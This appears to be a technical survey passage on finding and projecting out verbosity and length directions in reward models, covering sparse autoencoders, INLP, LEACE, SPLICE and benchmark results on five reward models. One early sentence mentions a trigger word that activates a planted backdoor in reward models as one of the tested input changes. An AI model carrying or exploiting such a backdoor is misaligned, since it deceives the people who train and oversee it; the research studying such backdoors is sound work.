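Their learned measurement comes from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a hidden state as a combination of directions from a fixed list, using only some of them at a time. In the standard form that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies to reward models, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

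ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so the decoder must reconstruct h from a z whose entries are mostly at or near zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and its column in W_d is the feature's direction in hidden-state space. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* selects features by how much their average activation rises after a change to the input:

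score(j) = E[z_j(changed)] − E[z_j(original)]

The changes are paraphrases, added phrases such as a safety warning, and a trigger word that activates a planted backdoor. The same formula would work for verbose and concise versions, and the decoder columns of the top features would then span the nuisance subspace. (The paper averages activations over all the tokens of a response at a chosen layer, so its directions do not automatically apply to the final vector that the reward head reads.)

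A uniform shift raises the same features on every prompt, so they are easy to find. When the shift depends on the prompt, whether the method finds it depends on how the autoencoder splits the shift into features. If one feature responds to wordy explanations and another to wordy code, both rise on average and the method finds both. But a single feature that rises for explanations and falls for code will have a score near zero, so the method misses it.

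Even when a feature is well chosen, its decoder column may be the wrong direction to remove. Liu and colleagues kept the selected attribute the same and compared removing the covariance direction with removing the decoder column on three benchmarks where superficial features often favour the wrong response. Averaged over five reward models, removing the covariance direction raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points, while removing the decoder direction raised it by about half a point on each benchmark. The decoder column probably does worse because it represents only what the other features leave for it to reconstruct, while verbosity is spread over several features. The covariance direction combines all of these contributions, including any from useful properties, so removing it may also remove useful information. That loss might not show up on benchmarks designed to penalise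 a preference for style.

Liu and colleagues also estimated the direction from the differences between preferred and rejected responses rather than from single hidden states. The gains fell by 2.9, 14.8 and 5.9 points. Those pairs consist of two independently written responses, which can differ in every respect, so the result is only weak evidence against using differences between pairs in which a rewriter has tried to change one thing.

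### How rewrite artefacts enter the direction

Rewrite artefacts affect pair differences the same way they affect scores. Suppose verbosity shifts the hidden state by v and the rewriter's tidying shifts it by a. Subtracting the shorter text's hidden state from the longer one's then gives v + a if the rewrite lengthened the original and v − a if it shortened it.

If all the rewrites lengthen responses, the estimated direction is v + a. When a is half as long as v and at right angles to it, this estimate is off by 27 degrees. With equal numbers of lengthened and shortened responses, a cancels in the mean difference but not in the singular vectors. There, S = vvᵀ + aaᵀ, so the artefact adds a second dimension to the subspace. Removing both dimensions removes tidiness from the score along with verbosity, and the reward model may stop penalising spelling mistakes.

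RATE's double rewriting is more useful here than equal numbers because it removes most of *a* from each pair difference instead of only from the average.

It is also possible to estimate the artefact and set it aside. Let m₊ be the average change in h from lengthening and m₋ the average change from shortening, both measured as rewrite minus original. Then

v = (m₊ − m₋)/2 and a = (m₊ + m₋)/2

The separate component for rewriting in Liu and colleagues' model serves a similar purpose. This component, the artefact feature, is one feature of their autoencoder. A term in the training loss rewards it for responding more strongly than the other features to every rewrite, whichever attribute the rewrite changes and in whichever direction. This makes the features for length, confidence and other attributes less likely to respond to the rewriting itself. The artefact feature is not used to estimate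 or apply the corrections.

The artefact term has a modest benefit. Correcting a single attribute raised accuracy by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks with the term, and by 5.4, 14.7 and 5.5 points without it. For two of the five reward models, GRM-3B and Mistral-7B, the correction worked better on all three benchmarks without the term. With only two random seeds, an average difference of less than one point could easily be chance.

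If the rewriter adds or drops facts when it changes a response's length, that difference remains in v, so a direction estimated from such pairs partly represents how much information the response contains.

### How many dimensions to keep

With n pairs, at most n singular vectors have non-zero singular values, and most of them will be noise. The usual first step is to look at the squared singular values, which show how much of the total squared length each dimension accounts for. If the first accounts for 60%, the second for 15% and each of the others for less than 1%, two dimensions are a reasonable choice, but real spectra often decline more gradually.

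A better guide is the share of *held-out* pair differences, from prompts that played no part in the estimate, that falls inside the subspace:

E(k) = Σ ‖V_kᵀδ_i‖² / Σ ‖δ_i‖²

Here V_k contains the first k singular vectors as columns. On the pairs used for the estimate, E(k) grows with k until it reaches 1. On held-out pairs, dimensions that only describe noise add very little to E(k). A random k-dimensional subspace captures a fraction k/d on average, where d is the number of entries in h. For ten dimensions out of 4,096, that is 0.24%.

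This still doesn't separate verbosity from rewriting artefacts, because the held-out pairs contain the same artefacts. Control pairs can help. Both members of a control pair are rewrites, and neither rewrite was meant to change the verbosity. A dimension that is as prominent in the control pairs as in the verbosity pairs doesn't belong in the nuisance subspace.

The variance along a dimension also doesn't show whether the reward head uses it. A second dimension with low variance but a large weight in w can matter more than a high-variance dimension with almost no weight. The most relevant test is therefore the effect on the score. A researcher can add dimensions as long as the score differences in individual held-out pairs keep shrinking, and stop when accuracy on ordinary preference comparisons starts to fall. Looking at individual pairs is important because, as in the toy example, nonzero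 differences can average to zero.

### Testing an estimate

The most basic test of whether p is a verbosity direction is to check that p·δ_i is positive for nearly all of the held-out pairs. The split has to be by prompt, because pairs from the same prompt share its content. Fein and colleagues estimate their direction from 293 open-ended prompts and test it on 512 different ones.

Testing a direction on held-out prompts from the same dataset can still overstate how well it works on other kinds of prompts. Fein and colleagues built their main length direction from school maths problems. They estimated a new one for the open-ended prompts, and they acknowledge that the quality of a correction depends on the dataset used to estimate the direction. Anyone who plans to use a direction on all kinds of prompts should test it on kinds that were not used to estimate it.

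A second test splits the prompts into two halves, estimates a direction from each and computes the cosine between them. Suppose the true shift has length s and the noise in a pair difference has a typical length of σ. With n pairs in total, the expected cosine is roughly

s² / (s² + 2σ²/n)

For s = 1, σ = 10 and n = 200, the cosine between the estimates from the two halves of the pairs is 0.5, even though the estimate from all 200 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.82 with the true direction. With 2,000 pairs, the two figures rise to 0.91 and 0.98. For k-dimensional subspaces, the corresponding measure is ‖V_AᵀV_B‖²/k, where V_A and V_B are the two estimates and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical, even if the singular vectors have rotated within them.

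Good agreement between the halves shows only that the estimate is precise. If GPT-4o corrects typos as it rewrites, both halves will contain the same artefact, and it won't lower their agreement. Liu and colleagues use a split-half test alongside their comparison of rewrites with natural pairs. For the natural pairs, they orient each hidden-state difference from less of the attribute to more, then average the differences. Rewrites and natural pairs have different weaknesses, so a direction found with both is more credible.

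The third test compares the estimate with random directions. This test is necessary but very easy to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 0.016, so removing a random direction changes almost nothing, and removing almost any direction with some structure changes more. A tougher test compares the estimate with a direction estimated in the same way from the control pairs, or with the leading principal component of ordinary hidden states. If removing one of those reduces the verbosity effect as much, the estimate isn't specific to verbosity.

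### Does length occupy one direction?

Fein and colleagues tested this with iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish verbose from concise responses by their hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random verbose response above a random concise one, so 0.5 is chance. After they removed one direction, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509 in AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 in the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. At least one more direction in the Skywork model therefore carries information about length.

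The first result is good evidence that one direction is enough to separate the concise maths solutions, which average 171 words, from the verbose ones, which average 477. It is weaker evidence that length itself has only one direction, because there is always a straight line between two clusters of points, even if responses of 250 or 350 words would lie far from it.

This can happen with a different kind of length, the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking this count. A linear regression on the model's internal vectors after the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the count lies along a single direction.

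Gurnee and colleagues averaged a language model's internal vectors for each count of characters in a line, from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisted curve rather than lying along a single direction, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. Removing this six-dimensional subspace sharply worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size. They could also change whether the model broke a line by replacing the count within those six dimensions alone.

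The count restarts at every line break, so it doesn't measure response length, and the vectors come from early layers of a model that isn't a reward model. Even so, an accurate linear prediction of response length in a reward model wouldn't prove that length occupies one direction.

If response length did lie on a curve, the pair difference would depend on the starting length. For example, if one pair spans a quarter-circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another spans the next quarter-circle from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), their differences are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The mean difference captures only the horizontal part, while the singular vectors span both dimensions. An easy check is to sort the pairs by the length of the concise version and compare the mean difference for the shortest third with that for the longest third. A low cosine between the two, with enough pairs in each group, would mean that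 one direction isn't enough.

### What a nuisance subspace still contains

So far, the nuisance subspace has consisted of directions found in the pair differences. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) instead looks for directions that carry meaning and treats everything else as nuisance.

Their data consist of 1,400 groups of sentences. One group starts from "What is the official language of France?" and contains 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning, such as a question about the country's currency. Half of each set serves for estimation and the other half for testing. From the changes in the hidden state they compute two matrices like S, one for paraphrases (S_sp) and one for changes of meaning (S_sc), and solve

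S_sc v = λ (S_sp + εI) v

The small constant ε keeps the calculation stable. A large λ means the hidden state moves a lot along v when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does. The k directions with the largest λ form the "invariant" subspace. With k = 32 and 4,096 entries in the hidden state, the remaining 4,064 dimensions form the nuisance part.

Dasgupta and colleagues then swapped one part of a sentence's hidden state for the same part from another sentence, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed (as a KL divergence, where 0 means no change). Across nine language models, the results were:

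| Part replaced | From a paraphrase | From a sentence with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.03–0.05 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Nuisance | 0.12–0.15 | 0.11–0.14 |

The invariant part behaves as intended, but the nuisance part does not, since replacing it with the nuisance part of a paraphrase should have made little difference. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the nuisance part probably still contains some meaning. That is plausible because the subspace is defined as everything left over, but the swaps don't prove it. If meaning were responsible, nuisance parts from sentences with a different meaning should have disturbed the output more than those from paraphrases, but they disturbed it slightly less. The test does show that the nuisance part affects the output and can't be discarded safely.

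The results were nearly the same for k = 1, 10 and 32. Comparing 10 with 32 is uninformative, because ten changes of meaning per group can produce at most ten directions with λ above zero. The agreement between 1 and 10 suggests that a single direction captures most of the difference in meaning within one group. However, each group has its own subspace, so the result doesn't support using one projection for all prompts.

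Building a reward model's nuisance subspace from verbosity differences is therefore safer than defining it by exclusion. The contrast with changes of meaning is still useful as a test. If p represents only verbosity, p·δ_i should be close to zero for pairs of responses that are equally wordy but differ in correctness. If correct answers consistently lie further along p than incorrect ones, removing p will also remove part of the reward for correctness.

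## What removing the subspace does to the score

Let the columns of a matrix V be the nuisance directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying a hidden state by P = VVᵀ gives the part of it that lies in the nuisance subspace, and the correction subtracts a fraction α of that part:

h' = h − αPh

For a single direction p, Ph is (p·h)p. Directions estimated separately usually overlap, so Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. Without this step, the correction would subtract the shared part more than once. With two identical directions and α = 1, the correction would reverse the component along p instead of removing it.

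### Editing the head instead

Because P is symmetric, it can move from the hidden state to the head:

r' = w·(h − αPh) + b = (w − αPw)·h + b

Correcting every hidden state therefore gives the same scores as leaving the hidden states alone and replacing the head once, by

w' = w − αPw

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equivalence to inspect a text classifier's weights. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits reward heads this way, which adds no computation when the model scores a response. The equivalence holds only when a linear head reads the projected vector directly. After a projection at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the changed vector nonlinearly, so in general no single w' gives the same scores.

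With one direction, the difference between two scores becomes

r'_A − r'_B = (r_A − r_B) − α(w·p)(p·(h_A − h_B))

The two responses change order only if the last term is larger than A's original lead. If w is perpendicular to p, no score changes, even if p clearly separates verbose from concise responses.

The edit also shortens w when α is at most 1, so score differences tend to shrink. The smaller scale doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. In policy training, the optimum depends on r/β, so a developer who keeps the old β will get a policy closer to the starting model.

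### The average effect on the construction pairs

Suppose p is the mean pair difference δ̄ scaled to length 1. Under the edited head, the average effect of verbosity on the pairs used to estimate p is

(1/n) Σ w'·δ_i = w'·δ̄ = w·δ̄ − α(w·p)(p·δ̄)

Since δ̄ = ‖δ̄‖p, the product (w·p)(p·δ̄) equals w·δ̄. Therefore

average effect after = (1 − α) × average effect before

At α = 1 the average effect is exactly zero. The proof doesn't depend on what the rewrites contain, so it holds for bad rewrites as well as good ones. Measuring zero on these pairs is therefore a useful check on the code but isn't evidence that the correction works.

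At removal strengths above 1, the average effect on the construction pairs changes sign. For HARVE, Liu and colleagues use validation data to choose strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, depending on the reward model. At 2.50, the average effect is −1.5 times its original value. This reversal suits their data, because each pair contrasts a good response with a flawed one that the model wrongly preferred, but it would be an overcorrection if the pairs were verbose and concise versions of the same content.

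At α = 1, the score difference left in a single pair is w'·(δ_i − δ̄), which needn't be small. Suppose w = (1, 1) and two pairs have differences (3, −1) and (1, 1). The original head gives the verbose version 2 extra points in both. The mean difference is (2, 0), so w' = (0, 1), and the verbose version now loses a point in the first pair and gains a point in the second. The edit removes the average bonus but makes the effect of verbosity, which was uniform before, vary from prompt to prompt.

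The proof also holds for any subspace that contains δ̄. The span of the leading singular vectors doesn't always contain δ̄, so removing that span can leave some average effect. But among subspaces of the same dimension, removing it minimizes the total squared length of the remaining pair differences, which usually reduces the effect on individual pairs.

On new prompts, the average effect vanishes only if the new mean difference lies along the removed direction, or if w' is perpendicular to what is left of that difference. With few fitting examples, some of the difference will remain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for a closely related method that, when the signal is strong, the leftover squared difference scales with d/n, where d is the number of entries in the vector and n is the number of fitting examples. This result applies after the vector is rescaled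 to have equal variance in all directions. With 4,096 entries and 500 examples, d/n is about 8, though only the part of the leftover difference along w' affects the score.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the hidden state has only two entries, quality and length, and w = (2, 1). A response gains 2 points per unit of quality and, wrongly, 1 point per unit of length. One researcher has rewrites that change only length, while another has rewrites that also add one unit of quality, perhaps because the language model included a useful fact each time. Both researchers remove the mean difference at α = 1.

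| | Clean rewrites | Rewrites that add quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pair differences | (0, 2) and (0, 4) | (1, 2) and (1, 4) |
| Mean difference | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Effects before the edit | +2 and +4 | +4 and +6 |
| Edited head | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Effects after the edit | 0 and 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

Although the average effect is zero in both columns, the contaminated edit lowers the reward for quality and penalises length. The clean edit leaves the reward for quality unchanged, and the resulting score does not depend on length.

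In a new pair of responses, one is better by 0.3 and longer by 3. The original head scores it higher by 2 × 0.3 + 3 = 3.6, and 3 of those points come from length. After the clean edit it leads by 0.6, all of which comes from quality. After the contaminated edit it trails by 1.05, because 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.05. The contaminated edit therefore reverses a ranking that the original head got right, though mostly because of length.

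The contaminated rewrites gain one unit of quality for every three units of length. The edited head gives them an average effect of zero, so a longer response now scores higher than a shorter one only if it gains more than a third of a unit of quality per unit of length. This one gains a tenth, so it scores lower.

A weaker edit would have been better here. At α = 2/3, the contaminated direction gives w' = (1.67, 0), which neither rewards nor penalises length. The average effect on the construction pairs is then 1.67, which is correct because the longer versions really are better. In practice, the right value of α isn't known in advance and has to be chosen using other data. For BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues pick the strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a fixed amount. This protects against damage like that in the example,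 but if the annotators themselves favoured length, a correct edit will also lower accuracy.

Contamination has the opposite effect in a reward model that penalises verbosity, as some newer ones do. With w = (2, −1), clean rewrites again give (2, 0). Contaminated rewrites give (2.1, −0.7), which keeps most of the penalty because the reward for the added quality had partly offset it.

### Effect, covariance and recoverable information

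A researcher who claims to have removed length from a score may mean one of three things:

- the average effect on counterfactual pairs is zero, w'·δ̄ = 0;
- the score has zero covariance with length over some set of responses, w'·C = 0, where C is the covariance of the hidden state with length;
- no linear model can predict length from the corrected hidden state h', so any head trained on h' starts without that information.

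On the construction pairs, removing δ̄ at α = 1 meets all three conditions if length means only the label "verbose" or "concise". Both groups then have the same mean hidden state. On natural responses, one condition can hold while another fails. The head (2, 0) from the clean edit ignores length completely, but its score still covaries with length if longer responses tend to be better. And if a developer edits the head instead of the hidden state, anyone can still recover the length from h.

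Requiring zero covariance between score and length on natural responses can itself create a bias. Suppose half the responses are good and half are bad, and 70% of the good ones but only 30% of the bad ones are long. A response gets 1 point for being good and *a* points for being long. Since 70% of long responses and 30% of short ones are good, their average scores differ by 0.4 + *a*. Zero covariance therefore requires *a* = −0.4, which makes a good long response score 0.4 less than an equally good short one.

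He and colleagues prove this for linear scores in general. If quality and the attribute are associated, a score that distinguishes good from bad on average can't both have zero covariance with the attribute overall and ignore it among equally good responses. The reason is that the overall covariance is the sum of two parts:

C = (average covariance within each quality level) + (part due to quality)

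If the overall covariance is zero but the part due to quality is not, the covariance within at least one quality level must also be nonzero. He et al. therefore remove only the covariance within each level. They tested this on image embeddings, not reward models. In chest X-rays, where a chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung, removing the overall covariance left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing only the within-level covariance restored most of the diagnostic performance that linear models had lost with the overall removal.

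Their method needs a quality label and a length label for every example. Clean counterfactual pairs provide the same comparison without labels, because both versions have the same quality. This is a strong reason to prefer them to a covariance over natural responses, provided the rewrites are clean.

### Where the method comes from

Fein and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to test whether length occupies one direction. INLP is Ravfogel and colleagues' method for removing attributes such as gender from text representations. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes the directions the classifier uses, until a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class. If the attribute has two values, each round removes one dimension. The algebra guarantees only that the classifiers already found no longer work, so the claim that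 no other linear classifier works is an inference from failing to train one.

INLP can take many rounds because the direction a classifier uses is generally not the mean difference between the groups. Projecting out the mean difference once makes the two group means equal, which is enough to defeat every linear classifier on the fitting data. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and disturbed the other relations between words less. Fein and colleagues found an AUC of 0.770 in the smallest Skywork model after one round of INLP. Removing the mean difference instead might have left less for a linear classifier to find.

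*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) gives an exact condition for this. For a discrete attribute, three statements are equivalent: all groups have the same mean vector, every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the attribute, and no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant one under any convex loss. For a continuous attribute such as word count, the result holds only for squared loss. A linear edit gives zero covariance if and only if it maps C to zero.

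Many edits do so, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For length, one can describe it as two regressions. The first predicts length from the hidden state, giving ẑ. The second predicts the score from ẑ, and the corrected score is what is left over:

r' = r − [Cov(r, ẑ) / Var(ẑ)] · (ẑ − average ẑ)

Belrose and colleagues' theorem holds for many ways of measuring the size of an edit, including the mean squared change in the score. By that measure, no other linear edit that removes the covariance changes this reward model's scores less.

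Ordinary projection and LEACE can produce very different scores. Suppose the first entry of h is quality and the second is quality plus length, where quality and length are independent. The head reads only the second entry, so w = (0, 1). Only that entry covaries with length, so ordinary projection deletes it and every response gets the same score. LEACE predicts length as the second entry minus the first and subtracts it from the second entry, which leaves quality as the score.

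LEACE needs the full covariance matrix of the hidden state. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, this matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, so estimating it takes far more responses than estimating a mean difference.

Retraining the head after the projection can undo part of the projection's effect. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from representations of biographies and predicted each person's profession. With the original classifier, the average gap between men and women in how often it correctly predicted a given profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the projected vectors, accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. No linear model could predict gender over the whole dataset, but one might still predict it within a profession, which is where they measured the gap. Ravfogel and colleagues warned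 of this in 2020, and for that reason trained each INLP classifier in their fairness experiments on a single profession.

### Overlap with quality

Let q be the direction in which the hidden state moves when quality improves. Removing a nuisance direction p changes the reward for quality from w·q to

w'·q = w·q − α(w·p)(p·q)

If p and q are perpendicular, the reward for quality stays the same. If they point partly the same way and the model rewards verbosity, that reward falls.

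The overlap can arise in two ways. The rewrites may have added quality, as in the example above, so that p is a poor estimate of verbosity. Or the rewrites may change only verbosity and p may be correct, but the model represents verbosity and quality along directions that aren't perpendicular, which nothing in a reward model's training prevents.

In the second case, one can protect the quality direction. Write v for the verbosity direction, also of length 1, let c = v·q be its cosine with q, and let u = v − cq be the part of v perpendicular to q. Then move the head only along u:

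w' = w − [(w·v) / (1 − c²)] u

This gives w'·v = 0 and w'·q = w·q, so verbosity no longer affects the score and quality affects it as much as before. The corresponding change to the hidden state is an oblique projection that removes v and leaves q unchanged. The edit must be larger when v and q overlap more. Its size is proportional to 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between v and q, and this factor is 2.3 at c = 0.9 and 7.1 at c = 0.99. If v and q point in the same direction, no edit can remove v and preserve q.

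Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed the general version, SPLICE (later papers call it SPLINCE), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It removes the vectors' covariance with the unwanted attribute, keeps their covariance with a task label unchanged, and moves the vectors as little as those two conditions allow. They also prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a linear head is then retrained without regularisation. Keeping the task covariance therefore matters mainly when the head is not retrained, as here.

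In their tests on language models, they removed gender stereotypes about professions and protected factual gender, as in "waitress". For Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE. SPLICE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in both models, but its factor was above the original for Llama 2 and below it for Llama 3, so keeping a covariance fixed doesn't keep the model's behaviour fixed.

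Protection can also make the score less accurate. The table below again uses w = (2, 1) and a mean difference of (1, 3), and gives the lead of a response that is better by 0.3. In the middle column, the rewrites added quality and the response is also longer by 3. In the last column, the rewrites changed only padding, which by itself shifts the hidden state by (1, 3), and the response has that much padding. The correct lead is 0.6 in both columns.

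| Head | Rewrites added quality | Padding itself shifts h by (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (2, 1) | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary removal, (1.5, −0.5) | −1.05 | 0.45 |
| Protected removal, (2, −0.67) | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Quality taken out of p before removal, (2, 0) | 0.6 | 2.6 |

Protected removal gives exactly the right result when the overlap is in the model's own representation, but it is the worst choice when the rewrites are contaminated. It still forces the average effect on the pairs to zero, so the whole adjustment falls on length. Taking the quality component out of p before removing it works when the rewrites are contaminated, but leaves a bonus of 2 for padding when the overlap is in the representation. It also no longer forces the average effect to zero. Holstege and colleagues criticize earlier protective methods on similar grounds, since those methods kept more task information but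 no longer stopped linear classifiers from finding the attribute.

The pair differences are the same in both columns, so a researcher can't determine from them which case applies and has to check whether the longer versions contain better content. The quality direction q also needs checking, because if it comes from natural preference pairs in which the better response is usually longer, it contains some length, and protecting it preserves part of the length bonus.

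### Why nonlinear dependence survives

Two groups can have the same mean but different distributions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

A linear reward head can't do what that network did, because it only takes a weighted sum of the entries of h. But the layers below it are nonlinear, so an entry of h may already depend on length in a complicated way. Suppose a model gives one extra point to answers of about 300 words and nothing to answers of 100 or 500. Lengthening an answer from 100 to 300 words gains a point, and lengthening one from 300 to 500 loses a point. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average effect is zero before any correction. The mean difference then has no component along w from this preference, so removing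 the mean difference direction leaves the preference in place.

Length can also change the spread of scores without changing their average. For example, suppose best-of-N chooses among 64 candidates, half verbose and half concise, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with mean zero. If length makes the standard deviation 1.5 for verbose candidates and 1 for concise ones, the best verbose candidate scores about 3.1 on average and the best concise one about 2.1. The winner is then usually verbose, even though the average effect and the covariance are both zero.

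*Shielded Representations* (2023) makes removal nonlinear by replacing INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and using the network's gradient at each vector to decide how to move that vector. Because the direction differs from one response to the next, no single edited head has the same effect, and the correction has to run every time the model scores a response. Belrose and colleagues point out that erasers fitted to one type of nonlinear predictor tend to fail against others. They conjecture that hiding an attribute from all nonlinear predictors without destroying other information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

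## Removing one direction at a time from five reward models

Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried the projection, which they call *mechanistic reward shaping*, on five openly available reward models. They handled each factor separately and didn't retrain the reward head.

The oldest of the five, DeBERTa, is a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series: Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B, whose names end with their parameter counts in billions. The fifth is AllenAI-Llama-8B. DeBERTa's developers took no measures against length bias, but the training of the other four was meant to prevent it.

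### Short wrong answers against long right ones

The verbosity direction comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with known answers. Each problem has three responses: a concise incorrect one, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a verbose correct one (477 words). The direction is the mean difference between the two correct responses, so the correctness of the final answer cancels out.

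The test is whether a reward model scores the correct response above the incorrect one, and random guessing would succeed half the time. When the correct responses are concise, length doesn't help identify them, and removing the direction left accuracy nearly unchanged in four of the five models. When the correct responses are verbose, a reward model that favours length will score them higher because they are long, and one that penalises length may score the incorrect response higher.

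Removing the direction reduced the share of cases in which DeBERTa scored the verbose correct response above the incorrect one from 83.7% to 46.6%. Its apparent skill at maths came mostly from scoring long answers higher. The projection probably destroyed little real ability to recognise a correct solution, because DeBERTa did hardly better than chance on a broad benchmark even before the edit. A successful correction should lower accuracy sharply here, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of success.

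AllenAI-Llama-8B had the opposite bias, and its accuracy when the correct answer was longer rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. Before the edit, a short wrong answer beat a long right one in 43.8% of cases. Measures against a preference for length had overcorrected, leaving a penalty for length large enough to outweigh correctness in many comparisons. The same projection fixed both models because it removes whatever weight the head gives to the direction, positive or negative, so a developer doesn't need to know the sign beforehand.

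Skywork-Llama-8B hardly changed. Its head may give the direction little weight, or the model may score correct answers so far above incorrect ones that a modest shift rarely reverses their order. The second explanation is plausible because the model's scores vary very widely.

The verbose solutions add explanation as well as words, so the gain for AllenAI-Llama-8B doesn't show whether the edited score has become neutral about padding or about explanation.

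### The same direction on other kinds of prompts

A direction built from school maths might work only on school maths, so Fein and colleagues applied it to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that covers areas including chat, safety and reasoning. On all but one subset, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The remaining subset has questions with several valid answers and uses its own scoring rule.

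The table shows each model before and after removing the verbosity direction. The middle column is the average score of the correct responses minus the average score of the incorrect ones, and the last column is the rank correlation between score and response length.

| Model | Accuracy | Average lead of correct responses | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% → 24.2% | 0.005 → −0.003 | 0.611 → 0.067 |
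| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% → 69.0% | 3.65 → 3.52 | 0.465 → 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% → 85.4% | 10.68 → 10.07 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% → 77.9% | 2.81 → 2.49 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% → 89.5% | 20.22 → 19.84 | 0.267 → 0.305 |

Mean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. To argue that this loss is acceptable, Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as a chosen margin. They set the margin at five percentage points, and every model passed.

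Five points is a generous margin. It was chosen because it is about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a correction could take a model from first place to fifth and still be close to passing. The test is uninformative for DeBERTa, which starts 1.4 points above chance and could fall to chance without failing. The actual losses are a better guide than the test. They are under one point for the three Skywork models and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. These losses are acceptable if the correction works, but they may not be negligible for a developer choosing between models that differ by a point or two.

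The correlations are harder to interpret. DeBERTa's falls from 0.611 to 0.067, as hoped, but it rises in the four newer models, and the rise is statistically significant for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as the removal of a penalty on long answers, although the correction would have made these models worse if the goal were zero correlation. Their interpretation fits the maths results for AllenAI-Llama-8B, since a model that unfairly penalises long answers will show a lower correlation than one that scores only content, and removing the penalty should raise it.

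But the correlation alone can't confirm this. All five models gave higher scores to longer responses on this benchmark before any correction, and nobody measured how much of that tendency the content justifies. A counterfactual test comparing padded and plain versions of the same response to RewardBench 2 prompts would settle the question, but it is missing here.

The correction lowers DeBERTa's scores by more as responses get longer, up to about 20% of the score. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it has little effect on responses up to about 2,000 characters, then raises the scores of longer ones by up to 20%. So a direction estimated from maths solutions of a few hundred words systematically changes the scores of much longer texts on other subjects, and it raises or lowers them as the maths results would predict.

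### Choosing the best of 64

Best-of-N is closer than RewardBench 2 to how developers use a reward model. A bias is also more likely to determine which response scores highest among 64 candidates than among the four in RewardBench 2.

All the candidates came from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On 512 AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers used the length-controlled win rate to compare the candidates chosen by the corrected score with those chosen by the original score. On 807 GSM8K problems, they checked whether the chosen solution was correct.

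| Model | Correlation with length within a prompt, AlpacaEval | Win rate of corrected against original choice, AlpacaEval | Correct choices, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
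| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% → 65.7% |

For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues used directions built from the longest and shortest responses to 293 other AlpacaEval prompts, and for GSM8K they fitted directions on 512 separate problems. These results therefore show that the method carries over to new prompts of a familiar kind, but not that the direction from the maths triplets works on open-ended prompts. RewardBench 2 is the only one of these tests that applied a direction from one type of prompt to very different ones.

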